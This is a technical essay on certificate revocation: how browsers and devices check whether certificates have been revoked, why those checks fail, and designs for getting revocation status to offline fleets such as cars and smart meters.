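Langley had tried a handful of browsers with one kind of failure. Liu and colleagues built 244 tests and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They created their own root CA, installed it in each browser and generated new certificates for every test. The tests varied chain length, which certificate was revoked, the use of CRLs or OCSP, and whether the website had an EV certificate. To make status unavailable, they used a server name that didn't exist, a "not found" error, a server that never replied, and an OCSP response of "unknown".

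By default, no browser checked every certificate and refused the site whenever status was missing. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, because it refused a site if it couldn't get the status of the site's own certificate. Internet Explorer 10 asked the user what to do. Firefox 40 accepted the site. Safari and Opera 31 accepted it except in a few situations, such as when the CRL for a particular CA certificate in the chain was missing.

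Mobile browsers did worse. None of the browsers tested on iOS, Android or Windows Phone requested the status of any certificate. Android's two browsers asked websites for a stapled OCSP response, but then accepted the certificate even if the response listed it as revoked.

The same study measured how many certificates a careful browser would have rejected. It found about five million valid website certificates in 74 scans of the whole internet between October 2013 and March 2015, and checked their status daily for six months. By the end, CAs had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, up from just over 1% before the Heartbleed flaw, and most of the revocations came after it. Just over 0.6% of the certificates that websites were still using had been revoked. Some of these were on servers belonging to Apple and the US government, so strict checking would also have blocked honest sites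 whose administrators had forgotten to install a replacement.

These tests show what the software did by default in 2015. They left out Firefox on Android, which wouldn't accept the researchers' root certificate, and most of the phone results came from simulators. The scans counted revoked certificates, not attacks, so they can't show how much harm the missing checks caused.

### Three failures under one name

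The 2015 results show three different failures that lead browsers to accept revoked certificates. Hard-fail directly addresses only one of them, though people often use "soft-fail" for all three.

| Failure | Example from 2015 | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The software never requests status | Every phone browser tested; Firefox, if a certificate offered only a CRL | Turning checks on, or sending the software a stored list |
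| The software requests status and receives none | Firefox accepted, while Internet Explorer 11 refused | A more reliable service, longer-lasting copies, or hard-fail |
| The software receives status and ignores it | Android's browsers accepted a certificate with a stapled "revoked" response | Correcting the software |

An attacker needs to block a revocation check only if the software makes the check and obeys the answer. A thief attacking an Android phone in 2015 didn't need to block anything. The FreeRADIUS server also ignored revocation status when it kept an old list in memory after a new one arrived, and even a perfectly reliable CA wouldn't have prevented that.

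"Unknown" responses are easy to mishandle in the same way. Because the responder has answered, the software may not treat the status as missing, even though the answer gives no reason to trust the certificate. Chrome, Safari, Internet Explorer and the newer version of Opera accepted certificates with this status, while Firefox refused them.

### Heartbleed and the certificates nobody revoked

Even a browser that checks every certificate's revocation status depends on someone reporting that a private key was stolen. The Heartbleed flaw let anyone read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, and left no trace in the server's logs. Thousands of owners should have revoked their certificates after a known date, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure how many did.

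Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, studied 628,692 certificates from the million most popular websites. They first had to work out which servers had been vulnerable to Heartbleed, since most had installed the fix before the scan. The flaw was in a feature called Heartbeat, which very few programs supported, so they could identify the affected program from the features each server offered. In a check against 8,651 servers that an earlier scan had shown to be vulnerable, this method recognised 98%.

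The researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys attackers could have stolen through Heartbleed. Three weeks after the bug's announcement, the owners had replaced only 27% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. In 60% of the replacements that the researchers attributed to Heartbleed, the owner didn't revoke the old certificate, so a thief with its key could keep using it. In about another 4%, the owner put the old key in the new certificate, so a thief could use that one too.

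The CAs' publishing schedules didn't cause the delays, since about 95% of revocation lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them. The number of revocations also fell every weekend, which suggests that the process depended on people. These delays belong to the "decide" stage of the exposure window. Some of the certificates would remain valid until 2020 if their owners never acted.

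Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell how many keys attackers stole, or which browsers received the revocations that owners did request. They mention a parallel study that searched stored network traffic and found no sign of attacks before the announcement.

Site owners may have no control over revocation if a hosting company holds the key. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) moved test domains away from four hosting platforms and tracked the old certificates. None of the platforms revoked them, and all kept presenting them until they expired. Four unnamed platforms can't represent the whole industry, but their behaviour shows that a former host can keep the ability to impersonate a site while browsers have no revocation to check.

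### How dependable status records are

The argument for availability depends on status services being unreliable, so their failure rate matters. In *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2021) requested the OCSP status of 49 million certificates 22 hours before each one expired in March 2020. About 1.08 million were revoked, most because Let's Encrypt had just revoked a large batch after finding a software bug. The researchers then requested the status of those certificates roughly every 12 hours for 100 days.

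Only 0.04% of more than 207 million requests timed out, but over the 100 days, 14% of revoked certificates from CAs other than Let's Encrypt had at least one timeout, compared with 0.07% of Let's Encrypt's.

Many people could tolerate hard-fail at a failure rate of 0.04%. Someone whose browser needed 50 fresh responses a day would lose access to a site about once every 50 days. At the 5.7% failure rate that Chung and colleagues measured from São Paulo in 2018, the same person would lose access nearly three times a day. An average for the whole internet can make hard-fail look harmless while users in one region, or customers of one CA, suffer most of the failures.

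Korzhitskii and Carlsson also found 589 certificates whose status changed from "revoked" to "good" after they expired. Two CAs defended this by pointing to the OCSP standard, whose definition of "good" ignores expired certificates. A browser with a correct clock would refuse an expired certificate anyway, but the change is more serious for signed programs, which people may install years after the signer's certificate has expired.

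The researchers measured from their own server and started on each certificate's last day, so their results can't show how quickly a new revocation appeared or how the responders behaved when queried from a hotel or a phone network.

### Revocation in Windows code signing

Software publishers sign their programs so that Windows can check who made them. A signature usually includes a timestamp from another service showing when the publisher signed. The timestamp lets Windows accept the program after the publisher's certificate expires. If the CA revokes the certificate, Windows compares the timestamp with the revocation date and rejects only programs signed after that date.

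Suppose a thief steals a publisher's key and signs malware on 10 March. The CA learns of this in June and revokes the certificate as of 1 June. Windows will keep accepting the malware because it was timestamped before that date. If the CA chooses 1 January instead, Windows will reject the malware along with every genuine program the publisher has signed since then.

In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that CAs had set the wrong revocation date for some certificates, so malware signed with them stayed valid after revocation. They also found that some revocations weren't delivered properly, which left computers trusting revoked certificates. *Code Signing*, an article on the same problems, reports an average of 171 days between the discovery of an abused certificate and its revocation. It also notes that CAs have to keep these revocations available indefinitely, because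 a timestamped signature doesn't expire with the certificate.

Langley expected soft-fail checks to be useful for code signing, and his reasoning about the attacker's position still holds. But a check can't protect anyone during the average of 171 days before the CA revokes the certificate, or afterwards if the revocation date is wrong. That average also excludes stolen keys whose abuse nobody discovered.

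Windows didn't always enforce existing revocations. Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, investigated malware called DirtyMoe, whose driver was signed with stolen certificates. Windows loaded drivers signed with revoked certificates, and because drivers run in the kernel, the usual permission prompt gave no protection.

### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's websites, including Gmail. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn browser makers, and it had no record of the Google certificate.

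Someone used that certificate to intercept connections in Iran. The interception became known in late August, when an Iranian user reported that Chrome would not open Gmail. Chrome had a built-in list of the CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated the breach, found requests for the false certificate's status in DigiNotar's OCSP logs. They came from about 300,000 internet addresses, over 99% of them in Iran. The victims' browsers had sent these requests and nobody had blocked them, but DigiNotar hadn't revoked the certificate, so its responder had no revocation to report and even a hard-fail browser would have accepted the certificate.

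DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate once the certificate became public, but it couldn't revoke the others it had no record of, because a CA revokes certificates by serial number. In September it changed its responder to return "revoked" for any serial number it didn't recognise. That helped only browsers that sent an OCSP query and received the response.

The browser makers solved the problem by updating their software to reject every certificate from DigiNotar. The updates covered false certificates that nobody had found, and an attacker couldn't undo an installed update by blocking OCSP. They also made every genuine DigiNotar certificate useless, including those on Dutch government websites, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. ImperialViolet reported the following February that Google, Microsoft, Opera and Mozilla all used software updates for serious incidents instead of online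 checks. Google built CRLSets partly to do this without making users restart Chrome.

The OCSP logs did let investigators estimate how many people the attacker had reached, and a browser that never sends queries leaves no such record.

### Apple's slow responder, 2020

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released its Big Sur operating system, Mac users around the world found that programs took minutes to open. When someone opens a program, a Mac may use OCSP to check that Apple hasn't revoked the developer's certificate. Apple's OCSP responder was overloaded and extremely slow.

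The check was soft-fail, so a Mac with no internet connection opened programs normally. The responder's partial failure caused more trouble than a complete outage would have, because it still accepted connections and Macs that were online kept waiting for its replies.

Some Mac users disconnected from the internet, and others blocked the responder's address. Blocking it got their programs working but also stopped their Macs from checking whether a developer's certificate had been revoked, which is what a malware author would want. Apple later promised to encrypt the checks, protect them better against server failures and add a setting to turn them off. Scott Helme cites the incident in arguing that OCSP should have ended sooner.

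Soft-fail therefore needs a time limit to provide the availability its supporters want. In Langley's 2012 figures, successful OCSP checks took a median of about 0.3 seconds and a mean of nearly a second, so some replies took much longer than others. A short limit lets more certificates through unchecked, while a long one keeps everyone waiting when a responder is slow. With a 15-second limit like the one Mozilla described, a user who opened ten programs one after another could wait two and a half minutes. Apple could avoid the wait by letting a program open while the check continued, but malware would then have time to run.

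### Browsers and other software in late 2026

Most browsers now rely mainly on revocations that their makers send them in advance. The table gives their normal behaviour for public websites and the long-standing defaults of some common non-browser software. The description of Safari dates from 2022.

| Software | What it checks by default | If it has no status |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox | A stored CRLite file, with OCSP for some certificates the file doesn't cover | Accepts |
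| Chrome | A CRLSet, which contains a small share of revocations | Accepts |
| Edge | Built on the same code as Chrome, with online checks off | Accepts |
| Safari | A compressed list from Apple, then OCSP if a certificate matches it | Accepts |
| OpenSSL, a library that many servers and devices use | Nothing, unless the application turns on CRL checks | Refuses, once checks are on |
| The Go programming language's standard library | Nothing | Accepts |
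| curl, a download tool, using Windows' own security software | Whatever Windows can fetch | Refuses, unless the user relaxes the rule |

Software outside browsers may skip revocation checks entirely or fail when status is unavailable. OpenSSL and Go leave revocation to the application's developer, so many programs never request status. Once a developer turns on OpenSSL's CRL checks, a missing list causes an error. The Windows version of curl can refuse a good server because a company's firewall blocks the CA, and its developers added an option to ignore such failures.

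A browser with a stored revocation list can still miss a particular revocation. In April 2026, APNIC obtained a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoked it the same day and confirmed that it was on the CA's published list. Two days later, Firefox 148, Chrome 147 and Safari all still accepted it.

The three browsers may have accepted the revoked certificate for different reasons. Chrome's list now seems to consist mostly of certificates whose keys were stolen, and APNIC doesn't mention giving key theft as its reason for revoking, so Google may have left the certificate out deliberately. Safari couldn't have confirmed a match through OCSP, because Let's Encrypt had closed its responders the year before. Firefox's result is the most surprising, since CRLite is supposed to include every revocation from public CAs. A fault at Mozilla's aggregator had caused the same symptom in June 2025, but this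 copy of Firefox might instead have missed an update. One certificate can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a user can't assume a revocation has taken effect within two days, even with a current browser.

### Where refusing has worked

A major browser could refuse sites with missing status, as Internet Explorer 11 did, at least for the site's own certificate. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many visitors it turned away, so their results don't establish whether the disruption was acceptable. Other browsers left the choice to users, in settings that few people would have had a reason to look for. Firefox had a hidden setting that required an OCSP response, and Apple's computers had one that made Safari refuse a site if any status was unavailable.

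Hard-fail is easier where one organisation runs both the CA and the verifiers. Chrome lets a company's administrator require a revocation check for certificates from the company's own CA, and refuses the connection if the check fails. The company can fix its own status server, and both an outage and a stolen key would harm the company itself. The same is true of a data centre operator that refuses AI accelerators whose attestation keys it can't check.

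The verifier also needs to get the status either before the moment of use or from the holder. A browser connects to new websites all day and often has no earlier response to fall back on. A pumping station deals with the same few handhelds, so it can download their status in advance and retry for days if it has to. If each list is valid for nine days and the station fetches a new one every day, it can lose its link for eight days before it has to refuse anyone. Must-Staple, which Firefox enforced, makes the holder fetch the status instead.

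Finally, people must still have something safe to do after a refusal. A hotel guest whose browser refuses the login page has no other way to get online. The water company could give each station a locked handwheel, so that a technician can still close a valve in a flood if the controller refuses their handheld. If closing a valve is always the safer action at a station, the company could also have the controller accept commands to close one when status is missing, but require current status for commands to open one.

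## How a device can tell recent status from old: clocks, nonces and counters

All the schemes so far assume that the verifier knows the date. For example, a pumping station's controller compares its clock with the dates on a revocation list, a stapled OCSP response or a one-day certificate. The CA's signature on an old message still verifies, so the controller can tell that the message has expired only by checking its dates. If the controller's clock is slow, it can accept an expired message as current. Hard-fail doesn't prevent this, because the controller has received a status that looks valid.

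### Replaying an old list

Suppose the water company's list 211 is dated day 4 and valid until day 13. The CA revoked handheld 4F21 later on day 4, so the handheld isn't on the list. Lists are public, and the thief keeps a copy. On day 60 the thief sets the controller's clock back to day 6 and supplies list 211. The signature is valid and day 6 falls between the list's two dates, so the controller accepts the stolen key. In Li and Feigenbaum's rule, *f* ≥ *u* − *d*, the thief has lowered *u*, the time of use.

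Setting the clock back also revives expired OCSP responses, expired short-lived certificates and old values from Micali's hash chains.

Even if the verifier's clock is correct, a thief can replay a "good" OCSP response until it expires, as Santesson and colleagues warn. If the response is valid for *L* and the clock is slow by *s*, the thief can replay it for up to *L* + *s*. Ito and colleagues also let verifiers accept responses for a short time after the "next update" date, to allow for clock differences. Their example for places without accurate network time is one day, which would give the thief an extra day. A fast clock makes the controller reject fresh responses from genuine technicians.

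### Where a device gets the time

Most devices count the vibrations of a quartz crystal from when they are turned on. The count doesn't include a date, so the operating system gets one from the network and uses the count to keep it current. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025) describes attacks on every part of this arrangement.

| Source of time | How an attacker can change it |
|---|---|
| Quartz crystal | Shine a laser on it to alter its frequency |
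| Operating system | Use administrator access to reset the clock |
| Network time | Delay the messages, or add malicious servers to the pool that devices consult |
| GPS | Replay satellite signals late, or replace the antenna with a cheap device that generates false ones |

Ordinary drift matters much less. The usual limit for network-synchronised clocks is 15 parts per million, or about eight minutes a year, which is trivial for a list that lasts nine days.

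A device's owner may want its clock to be wrong. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the operating system can't read or alter, but the clock it relies on is often outside that area. According to *TriHaRd* (2025), the operating system can rewrite the time counter on recent Intel processors, and the software that runs virtual machines can shift or rescale the value each virtual machine reads.

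Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, review the alternatives for keeping trusted time. Intel deprecated the trusted-time function of SGX, its trusted execution environment (TEE), in 2020. A TPM, a separate security chip, has its own clock, but the chip's owner can make that clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a device would accept a nine-day revocation list for more than 13 days. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two newer technologies that protect whole virtual machines, protect the time counter from tampering by the software that runs those machines, but the virtual machine still needs a trustworthy date to start counting from.

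Machines can also check the time with one another. In a protocol called Triad, a machine that has been interrupted requests the time from its peers and adopts any answer that is ahead of its own. Bettinger and colleagues built a version of Triad and attacked it by delaying some of one machine's messages to the time server. This made that machine's clock run fast, and the uncompromised machines adopted its time. A verifier whose clock had jumped ahead would reject valid status. Delaying different messages slowed the compromised machine's clock, which would let it accept expired status.

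### Time spent switched off

A counter that runs only while a device is on can't measure how long the device was off. For example, the toolkit in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) gives protected programs a timestamp that counts from the last restart.

If a controller saves its count when it shuts down and resumes from there, a nine-day list will last for 216 hours of running time. Someone who ran the controller for only an hour a day could keep the list in use for 216 days.

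A battery can keep a controller's clock running through a power cut, until the battery runs out or someone removes it. A controller without a battery should treat all its stored revocation status as expired after a restart, until it can get the time from a trusted source. At a station with no network link, every power cut would then lock out technicians until someone came to set the clock from a trusted source.

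### Timestamps, nonces and epoch markers

The IETF's attestation architecture, RFC 9334, describes three ways to show that a report is recent. They also work for revocation status.

| Method | Messages | Who must be connected | Greatest age of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The device signs the report and the time | Nobody at the moment of signing | The verifier's limit plus the clock error |
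| Nonce | The verifier sends a random number, and the device returns it in a signed report | The verifier and the device, in both directions | The time since the verifier sent the number |
| Epoch marker | A trusted party sends everyone a marker at intervals, and the device signs the latest one with its report | The device and the verifier, to receive markers | The period for which the verifier accepts a marker, plus any delay in delivering new ones |

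Timestamps suit offline use because a device can collect a signed result in advance and present it later, but all parties need roughly synchronised clocks. If a verifier accepts reports up to ten minutes old and its clock may be two minutes behind the device's, it could accept a report that is twelve minutes old.

With a nonce, the verifier needs only a timer. If it sends the nonce and receives the signed report three seconds later, the device must have signed within those three seconds. The verifier has to remember each nonce it has sent. The report's contents may be older than the signature, since a device can record measurements at startup and sign them hours later. If the verifier trusts the device's timer, the device can state how old the measurements were when it signed them, and the verifier adds that age to the three seconds.

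The reply to a nonce can be slow. The controller in the valley could give a nonce to a visiting technician's handheld at 10:00 on Monday. At the depot, the CA would sign the nonce together with its newest list, and the technician would bring both back at 10:00 on Tuesday. The controller's timer would show that 24 hours had passed, so the CA must have signed within that time, even if the controller had no record of the date. If the power failed in between, the controller would have to discard the nonce and start again.

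Epoch markers need only a one-way broadcast, and only the sender needs a clock. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft IETF standard, calls the sender the Epoch Bell. If the sender issues a marker every hour and the verifier accepts the latest two, a report can be up to two hours old, plus the time the next marker takes to arrive.

An attacker who blocks the markers can keep a verifier in a past epoch indefinitely, so the two-hour limit no longer holds. The IETF notes that verifiers can detect missing or reordered markers if the network protocol supports it, but that an attacker can still delay them. Anyone who steals the Bell's signing key can also issue false markers.

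For slow radio links, Birkholz and colleagues suggest giving a device a list of markers in advance, to use one at a time, so that the verifier can reject a repeated report. But the list doesn't limit a report's age, because a device that has all the markers could sign several reports while its firmware was healthy and send them after someone had tampered with it.

### List numbers that only go up

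A controller can reject old lists without a reliable clock if it stores the highest CRL number it has accepted in a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware whose value can only increase. A controller that has accepted list 212 will reject list 211, whatever date the thief has set. Ordinary memory isn't enough, because someone could copy its contents and later restore the old number.

The counter doesn't help if newer lists never arrive. Suppose the CA has issued list 240 but the thief has blocked everything after 212. The controller still has 212 as its highest number and no sign that it has missed 28 lists, so it accepts every key the CA has revoked after list 212. If it never received list 212, it will also accept list 211. A new controller has the same problem unless the installer enters the current number.

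The controller needs a clock or a nonce to detect that lists are missing. The signed dates it has already seen can help protect the clock. If it has accepted a list dated day 50, the true date can't be earlier, so it should refuse to set its clock to an earlier date. The thief could still hold the clock at day 50 and keep that list in use.

### A fresh report from a revoked key

A nonce in an attestation proves that someone with the key signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce, but it doesn't show whether the manufacturer had already revoked the key.

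Suppose the depot's server requires an attestation before it lets a handheld onto the company's network. A thief has copied the attestation key from a handheld's chip and uses it on a laptop.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The manufacturer's OCSP responder signs a "good" response for the key's certificate, valid for 48 hours |
| Tuesday 12:00 | The manufacturer revokes the certificate |
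| Wednesday 09:00:00 | The depot's server sends a nonce |
| Wednesday 09:00:01 | The thief's laptop signs a false report containing the nonce |
| Wednesday 09:00:02 | The server checks the nonce, the signature and Tuesday's OCSP response, and accepts the report |

The report is at most two seconds old, but the key's status is 23 hours old. The thief can answer as many new nonces as the server sends, and the attack will work until Tuesday's response expires at 10:00 on Thursday. Sending nonces more often wouldn't shorten that time.

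The server also needs a signed response from the manufacturer's OCSP responder. It sends the responder a new nonce and accepts only a response that contains it. Because the nonce is new, the responder must have signed the response on Wednesday morning. The response shows that the manufacturer revoked the certificate at noon on Tuesday. The thief can't forge this response because the stolen key can't sign for the responder.

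If the server is offline but the handheld is connected, the handheld can forward the server's nonce to the responder and return the signed response. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar exchange for epoch markers. The server also needs the status of any CA certificates between the attestation key and the root, because the IETF requires verifiers to check the whole chain for revocation.

A response with the right nonce can still contain old information, because the nonce shows only that the signature is recent, not that the "this update" time is. A responder that takes its data from a list issued at 10:00 on Tuesday could sign a new response on Wednesday that still gives the status as "good", even if the certificate has since been revoked. The server therefore also has to limit the age of "this update".

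### When the OCSP response has no nonce

Under Sharma's standard, a verifier that sends a nonce must make it at least 32 bytes long. Responders that support nonces must accept lengths from 16 to 32 bytes but may leave longer nonces out of the response, so a nonce of exactly 32 bytes is the safest choice.

The nonce must also be unpredictable. A one-byte nonce has only 256 possible values, so a thief could collect a "good" response for each one before the revocation and then answer any request until those responses expired. With 32 random bytes, there are far too many values to collect.

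The larger weakness is that a responder may omit the nonce even when the verifier asks for one. An attacker on the network can therefore intercept the request and return an earlier response that has no nonce. The verifier can't distinguish this from a reply by an honest responder that signs its responses in advance.

Verifiers that follow the profile by Ito and colleagues accept such responses and rely on the dates, so asking for a nonce doesn't stop the attack. The verifier may receive a response as old as the status lifetime, which is 48 hours in the depot example. Sharma proposes shortening that lifetime.

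The profile makes an exception if the verifier can tell that the responder supports nonces. The verifier must then reject any response that lacks the nonce it sent. OCSP itself gives responders no way to signal this support. A company that runs its own responder can avoid the problem by programming its verifiers to require a nonce in every response.

A verifier can also use a response with the right nonce to correct its clock, because the response includes the time the responder signed it. If the response arrives three seconds after the request was sent, the signing time is at most three seconds behind the responder's clock. The IETF describes a similar method, in which one nonce exchange measures the difference between two clocks and later messages need only timestamps. A station with an occasional link could make one such exchange after each restart, then check the dates on stapled responses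 offline for as long as its clock kept running.

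## Getting status to fleets that are rarely online: vehicles, meters and offline checkers

The water company owns its CA, handhelds and stations, and its technicians return to a depot. Larger fleets are harder to supply with status. Cars pass unfamiliar vehicles at speed, electricity meters share a slow radio network, and border posts check documents from other countries. Engineers have proposed lists, carried proofs and expiring certificates, but much of the evidence on how well these work comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

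### Two seeds for each revoked car

In the US design for vehicle-to-vehicle warnings, each car broadcasts signed messages giving its position and speed up to ten times a second. A nearby car checks the signature and decides whether to warn its driver, for example of an imminent collision. The two cars have had no previous contact, and both may be offline at that moment.

Privacy complicates revocation. Anyone with roadside receivers could follow a car that used one certificate for years. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that gives each car at least 20 certificates for each week to switch between, to make this harder. A car stores up to three years' supply, and a full supply is at least 3,120 certificates. If each were listed by an eight-byte identifier, the size the design uses for other kinds of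 certificate, the list would take 25 KB for one car and 250 MB for 10,000 cars.

The design instead revokes all of a car's remaining certificates by publishing two 16-byte seeds. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each pick a random seed for the car and hash it once a week to get the next week's seed. From each week's seed, each authority computes a secret value for every certificate valid that week. The CA combines the two authorities' values for a certificate into a 9-byte "linkage value" and includes it in the certificate. Neither authority can work out a car's linkage values alone, so neither can track the car.

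The example below replaces the real hash with the toy function from Micali's hash chain, which returns the remainder when *x*² + 1 is divided by 101. For certificate *j*, each authority adds *j* to its seed and squares the result. The CA adds the two squares, divides the sum by 101 and keeps the remainder.

| Week | First seed | Second seed | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7 | 5 | 100 | 29 |
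| 30 | 50 | 26 | 98 | 54 |
| 31 | 77 | 71 | 57 | 56 |
| 32 | 72 | 93 | 25 | 58 |

Suppose the system revokes the car in week 30 and publishes 50 and 26. Any car that receives these two numbers can compute the rows for weeks 30, 31 and 32, and reject a certificate containing 57 in week 31. With a real hash function, nobody can work backwards to week 29, so the car's earlier trips stay private.

A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes about 400 KB, and carmakers are expected to provide room for at least that many entries. A receiving car has to compute 200,000 linkage values each week, which take up 1.8 MB, and can then check each message with a single lookup. If the list outgrows a car's storage, the car keeps the most relevant entries, such as those for its own region or for the worst misbehaviour, and will accept messages from the other revoked cars.

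Brecht and colleagues considered relying on expiry instead of a revocation list, but doubted that cars could connect often enough to renew their certificates. A later proposal, *CATS* (2025), uses certificates that last 24 hours at most, so a car that spent a long weekend in a garage without signal would have no valid certificate when it left.

*Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (Khodaei and Papadimitratos, 2020) raises two objections to the US design. Publishing the seeds late in a week reveals which of that week's earlier messages came from the revoked car. The design also has no temporary revocation, so a car with a faulty sensor can return only by repeating its initial setup, even if the fault lasted only an hour.

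### Passing the list from car to car

Khodaei and Papadimitratos cite figures showing that the average commuter drives 46 minutes a day, and delivering a full revocation list can take longer than the trip. Roadside transmitters could send the list, but covering a whole country would be expensive. Brecht and colleagues therefore propose that a few cars receive the list from a transmitter or a mobile network and pass it to others they meet. They cite a simulation in which a single roadside transmitter supplied the whole Zurich area within a few hours.

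Two passing cars may not have time to exchange the whole revocation list, so they exchange pieces. If only the complete list is signed, a malicious car can send out false pieces, and the victims will discover the problem only after assembling them. The CA could sign every piece, but an attacker could then flood cars with forgeries, and checking their signatures would take up processing time the cars also need for hundreds of safety messages a second.

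Khodaei and Papadimitratos put a Bloom filter, a short fingerprint of the current revocation list's pieces, inside some of the certificates that cars already broadcast. A car that has verified such a certificate can test each piece with a few hashes. It also requests only the pieces for its region and the length of its trip. In their simulations, 95% of the cars in a 15 km by 15 km area had the latest list within 15 seconds, using at most 25 KB a second. At that rate, the full 400 KB list would need 16 seconds of unbroken contact, so most of the benefit for short encounters comes from leaving out irrelevant entries.

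Other designs do more of the work at the roadside. In *Token-based Vehicular Security System (TVSS)* (2024), roadside units store the global revocation list and give passing cars a short local one, which cut the data sent during revocation 13-fold in tests. The units in *SALT-V* (2025) broadcast a signed message, typically once a second, that contains the time and a Bloom filter of revoked certificates, so a car in range gets a trustworthy clock reading and current status together. By the formula the proposal uses, a filter for 10,000 certificates with a 1% error rate takes about 12 KB, and cars would ignore about one unrevoked certificate in a hundred.

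All these schemes depend on the receiving cars getting an update. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes acting on the sender instead. A trusted component in each car stops using the car's credentials when it learns they have been revoked. The paper describes the scheme as the first to guarantee an upper limit on revocation time against strong network attackers. If an attacker can block every message, the limit holds only if the component also stops after going long enough without receiving one. An honest car that stays out of range therefore loses the use of its credentials too.

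In the US design, an outdated revocation list in a car does limited harm because the applications only warn drivers and never brake or steer, so a false message from a revoked car produces a false alarm. In their risk assessment, the designers were mainly concerned that drivers would switch the system off after too many false alarms. An outdated list would be much more dangerous if cars braked automatically in response to messages.

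### Electricity meters and the cost of each update

Smart meters have power and stay in one place, but they often have little bandwidth to share. They relay one another's readings to a gateway over a mesh network, so each meter needs to check its neighbours' certificates. Some of these certificates last as long as the meter, so a revoked one can stay on the revocation list for decades.

*Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (Cebe and Akkaya, 2019) compared three ways to handle 30,000 revocations. The last column follows from the filter's size.

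| Method | Stored on each meter | Time per check | Good meters that look revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CRL | 690 KB | 4.1 ms | None |
| Bloom filter | 46 KB | 0.06 ms | About 3 in 1,000 |
| Accumulator | 1 KB | 9.8 ms | None |

The accumulator is a carried proof. The utility assigns a prime number to each certificate and multiplies the primes of all the revoked ones to get *u*. It then publishes *A* = *g*ᵘ, where *g* is a fixed public number and all calculations use remainders modulo a large number *N*. A meter with prime *x* proves that *x* isn't a factor of *u*. In that case, and only then, the utility can find whole numbers *a* and *b* for which

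*au* + *bx* = 1.

The meter's proof consists of *a* and *w* = *g*⁻ᵇ. Its neighbour checks that *A*ᵃ = *w*ˣ × *g*.

Suppose the revoked meters have primes 3 and 5, so *u* is 15 and *A* is *g*¹⁵. For a good meter with prime 7, 1 × 15 − 2 × 7 = 1, so its proof is *a* = 1 and *w* = *g*². The neighbour computes (*g*²)⁷ × *g* = *g*¹⁵, which equals *A*. The meter with prime 5 can't get a proof, because 15*a* + 5*b* is always a multiple of 5, so it can't equal 1.

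If the utility then revokes a meter with prime 11, *u* becomes 165 and the good meter needs a new proof, *a* = 2 and *w* = *g*⁴⁷. Every revocation therefore changes the proof of every good meter. A meter with a new proof and a neighbour with an old *A* will reject each other, even though neither has been revoked. Because meters refuse any neighbour without a matching proof, a meter that misses an update may lose contact with the neighbours that would have relayed the next one.

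Cebe and Akkaya acknowledge this need for tight synchronisation and warn that an attacker could disrupt it by dropping packets. A compromised meter is well placed to do this if it relays other meters' updates. Cebe and Akkaya expect utilities to manage their networks closely enough to keep every meter synchronised.

The researchers simulated networks of 81 and 196 meters, in which messages crossed six and nine links on average, and built an 18-node network from Raspberry Pis spread across one floor. The accumulator reached all the meters soonest in every case. The small real network took longer than the larger simulated ones because walls and interference caused losses that the simulator did not model. When the researchers sent out 1,000 further revocations, the Bloom filter performed worse than a delta CRL because the utility had to rebuild and resend the whole filter.

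The storage figures exaggerate the accumulator's advantage. Every meter needs its own proof, which travels across six to nine links, so each update causes 6 to 9 KB of radio traffic per meter. A utility also knows all the certificates it has accepted, so it could use an exact compressed list like a Clubcard. For a million meters with 30,000 revoked, the theoretical minimum size of such a list is about 24 KB, roughly half the size of the Bloom filter and without its errors. If every meter relayed the list once, the traffic would be 24 KB per meter. The accumulator therefore reduces radio traffic roughly three- or fourfold compared with the best list, far less than the factor of 690 that separates it from a plain CRL. A meter that missed an update could also keep using its old list, though the information would be out of date.

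### Gateways, firmware and a server that needed restarting

The gateways in *Atlas* store each manufacturer's revocation filter and can also forward renewal requests for a device that connects only occasionally. The manufacturer's server first checks that the gateway is authorised to act for the device. The private key stays on the device.

Renewal in *Atlas* starts 30 days before a certificate expires, so a device can miss about a month of contact without losing its identity. But the device normally keeps its original factory key, so renewal alone doesn't stop a thief who has copied that key, and the gateway still needs regular updates. In tests on real devices, *Atlas* took about five seconds to issue a certificate and added 17 milliseconds of delay to messages, but the tests didn't measure how quickly a revocation reached the gateways.

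*Towards security recommendations for public-key infrastructures for production environments* (Yunakovsky, Kot and colleagues, 2021) recommends including revocation lists in firmware updates for factory equipment with no network connection. Someone already has to bring the firmware to the device, and the device already checks its signature. The operator has a reason to install it because it fixes faults. But if the maker releases firmware every three months and the operator takes a month to install it, the device's list can be four months old. The paper therefore also recommends limiting the lifetime of certificates on isolated devices. It reports no trial of this advice.

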